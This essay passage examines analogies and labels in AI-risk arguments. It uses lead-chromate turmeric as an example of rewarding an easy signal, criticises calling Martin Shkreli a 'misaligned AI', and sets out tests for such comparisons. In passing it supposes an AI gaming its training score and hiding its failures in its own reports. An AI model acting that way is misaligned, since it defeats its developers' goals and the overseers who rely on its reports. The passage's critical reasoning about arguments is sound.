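A real case can also show that something is possible. One example of serious harm done without hatred or genius is enough to disprove the common assumption that a dangerous AI would have to hate us or be vastly cleverer than us. One catalogue of thirteen AI risks pairs each of them with historical precedents, and some of these are very good examples of this. In Bangladesh, buyers took a bright yellow colour as a sign of good turmeric, so some traders dusted poor roots with lead chromate, a vivid but poisonous pigment that damages children's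 brains. The traders wanted to sell turmeric, not to poison anyone. The buyers were rewarding something easy to see instead of the quality they cared about, and developers can make the same mistake when they train an AI system to get high scores.

The turmeric example passes both of Bartha's conditions without identifying any trader. The connection in the source is clear, because buyers paid more for colour and pigment was a cheap way to add it. The same connection could hold for an AI system whenever gaming its score is easier than doing the work.

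Shkreli is a worse choice for this lesson. Cote called the Daraprim scheme "particularly heartless and coercive", and a reader who already despises him will probably conclude that bad people do bad things. A writer on AI risk wants to explain nearly the opposite, that a system can do terrible harm without being cruel. The better known and more hated the person, the more likely readers are to blame the person's character and miss the mechanism.

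*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* defends a more ambitious use of comparison, as support for a conclusion. One such argument is that governments should regulate AI because it may do more harm than good, which is why they regulate cigarettes. The argument works only if AI and cigarettes are alike in the ways that justify regulation. *Analogy Bank* refers readers to Matthew Barnett for how analogies mislead people who mistake an illustration for an argument.

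### Choosing the example

Writers usually pick their examples after they have decided what to say. Someone who wants AI to sound dangerous may compare it to a baby chimpanzee, which is charming at first but can attack its owner once it grows up. They could instead have chosen a golden retriever, which is also an animal raised by people. Either example can show that an outcome is possible, but not that we should expect it from AI. A reader who hears only about the chimpanzee may mistake the possible outcome for the expected one.

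The problem is worse with named people because writers have so many to choose from. Suppose that one executive in 1,000 would exploit sick patients if given the opportunity. A writer choosing among 50,000 executives could then find about 50 such people. If the true share were one in 10,000, there would still be five. The writer needs only one, so the essay would look the same either way.

The catalogue of precedents has this weakness too. It describes many hired armies that turned on their employers, such as the Praetorian Guard in Rome and the Wagner Group in Russia, but estimating how often this happens would also require counting the loyal ones, such as the pope's Swiss Guard, which has served since 1506. A fair study of Shkreli's kind of conduct would likewise start with every company that bought the only treatment for a disease, then count how many raised the price sharply and how long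 regulators took to respond.

Defenders of analogies can reasonably reply that nobody has a tested theory of AI systems that don't exist yet, so people who reject analogies must rely on something else, often the expectation that present trends will continue. That expectation is also a judgment about which past cases resemble the future. One suggestion is to present analogies in pairs, such as the chimpanzee and the retriever, and explain why the better one fits. For a claim about a powerful person, the pair might be Shkreli and an executive who had a similar monopoly but kept the price low.

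### Choosing the word

A label can mislead even when it is technically correct. *The Central Fallacy* describes what Scott Alexander, who also answered Chiang, named the noncentral fallacy and called the worst argument in the world. The speaker puts something in a category whose typical members people hate, so that people will hate it too, even though it lacks the features that make them hate the others. For example, Martin Luther King was technically a criminal because he broke the law. But people dislike criminals because they are greedy and prey on the innocent, and neither was true of King.

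"Misaligned AI" is a category of this kind, and its best-known example is the paperclip maximizer. Shkreli fits a loose definition of the term because he pursued his own aims at other people's expense. But unlike the paperclip maximizer, he could not copy himself or outwit every regulator, and he threatened some patients and investors, not all of humanity.

The comparison can mistakenly make Shkreli seem as dangerous as an imagined superintelligence. *The Central Fallacy* takes its title from the opposite mistake, which is using a mild member of a category to excuse a serious one. One example is asking why anybody should worry about controlling AI when people lose control of their cars every day. Someone could use Sortale's satire in the same way, by arguing that we have survived Shkreli and will therefore survive misaligned AI.

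*Defending the Non-Central Fallacy* argues that people who use such labels often have a real similarity in mind. Someone who says that capital punishment is murder may be raising a good question about why we should so easily accept "he was evil" as an excuse from the state when we would not accept it from an ordinary killer. One reader answered that anyone who can explain why the similarity matters can make the same argument without the label. That seems right in Shkreli's case, since a writer who means that an executive can do great harm before a court stops him can say that directly.

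Other readers raised a different defence in reply to Alexander's original essay, which he published under the name Yvain. If somebody thinks murder is wrong because it is murder, showing that something is murder is a good argument to that person. Similarly, someone who objects to all unaccountable power can put an executive and an AI system in the same category without committing a fallacy. But they would still have to show that the executive is unaccountable, and Shkreli was in prison when Sortale wrote.

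The label can also distort blame. Calling a person "misaligned" can sound like accusing them of something monstrous, yet it doesn't specify any act they could deny. It can also sound like an excuse, because people don't usually blame a machine for the aims it got from training. Describing fraud as misalignment can therefore make it seem like a technical fault. But Shkreli chose to send false reports, and a jury held him responsible.

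A person's character also doesn't settle whether what they say is true. A reader of *Defending the Non-Central Fallacy* gave the example of André Bloch, a mathematician who committed murder but whose theorem is still true. Chiang's explanation of the billionaires' warnings could lead readers to make the mistake of judging those warnings by the billionaires' character.

### How to test the claim

To assess one of these comparisons, a reader can start by asking what mechanism the person and the AI system supposedly share. Calling both "ruthless" or "powerful" describes a resemblance but doesn't explain how the harm happens. "He reported his own results, so he could hide his losses" is a mechanism because it connects a feature of the situation to the harm, and the reader can then look for that feature in an AI system.

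Another test is whether any evidence could show the claim to be false. If Shkreli's crimes count as evidence of misalignment, and good behaviour would have counted as hidden misalignment, then the label doesn't depend on anything he did. A claim about self-reporting, however, can be tested, because investigators can compare an AI system's reports with independent records. If the reports prove honest across many tests, including tests where lying would have benefited the system, the comparison with Shkreli's investor letters is much weaker.

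Finally, the reader can replace the AI term with an ordinary one and see what is left.

| Claim | Shared mechanism | What would count against it | In ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shkreli is a misaligned AI | None stated | Unclear | Shkreli is a bad man |
| Shkreli hid his losses as an AI might hide its failures | Reporting on one's own work | AI reports that match independent records even when lying would pay | People who report on their own work can lie about it |
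| Courts couldn't stop Shkreli, so they can't stop AI | Long delay before a ruling | The 2022 ruling against him | Courts can take years to act |
| An AI loyal to one person would be like Greebel | A skilled helper with one person's aims | AI systems that refuse harmful requests from that person | A loyal helper can harm others |

Almost nothing is left of the claim in the first row when it is restated in plain language, which suggests that it was persuasive mainly because of the AI term. The third claim becomes weaker but more accurate. In plain language, the remark that Altman's return was like an AGI "breaking out of the box" becomes the claim that he was very persuasive and had powerful allies.

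Ordinary words also make it clearer what evidence a critic needs. A critic who calls someone dishonest should be able to point to a false statement and a reason to think the speaker knew it was false. "Misaligned" has no such standard when people apply it to a person. Cote described Shkreli's conduct as "egregious, deliberate, repetitive, long-running, and ultimately dangerous". Those words are harsher than anything in Sortale's satire, and Cote gave her reasons for them in a 135-page ruling that Shkreli could appeal.
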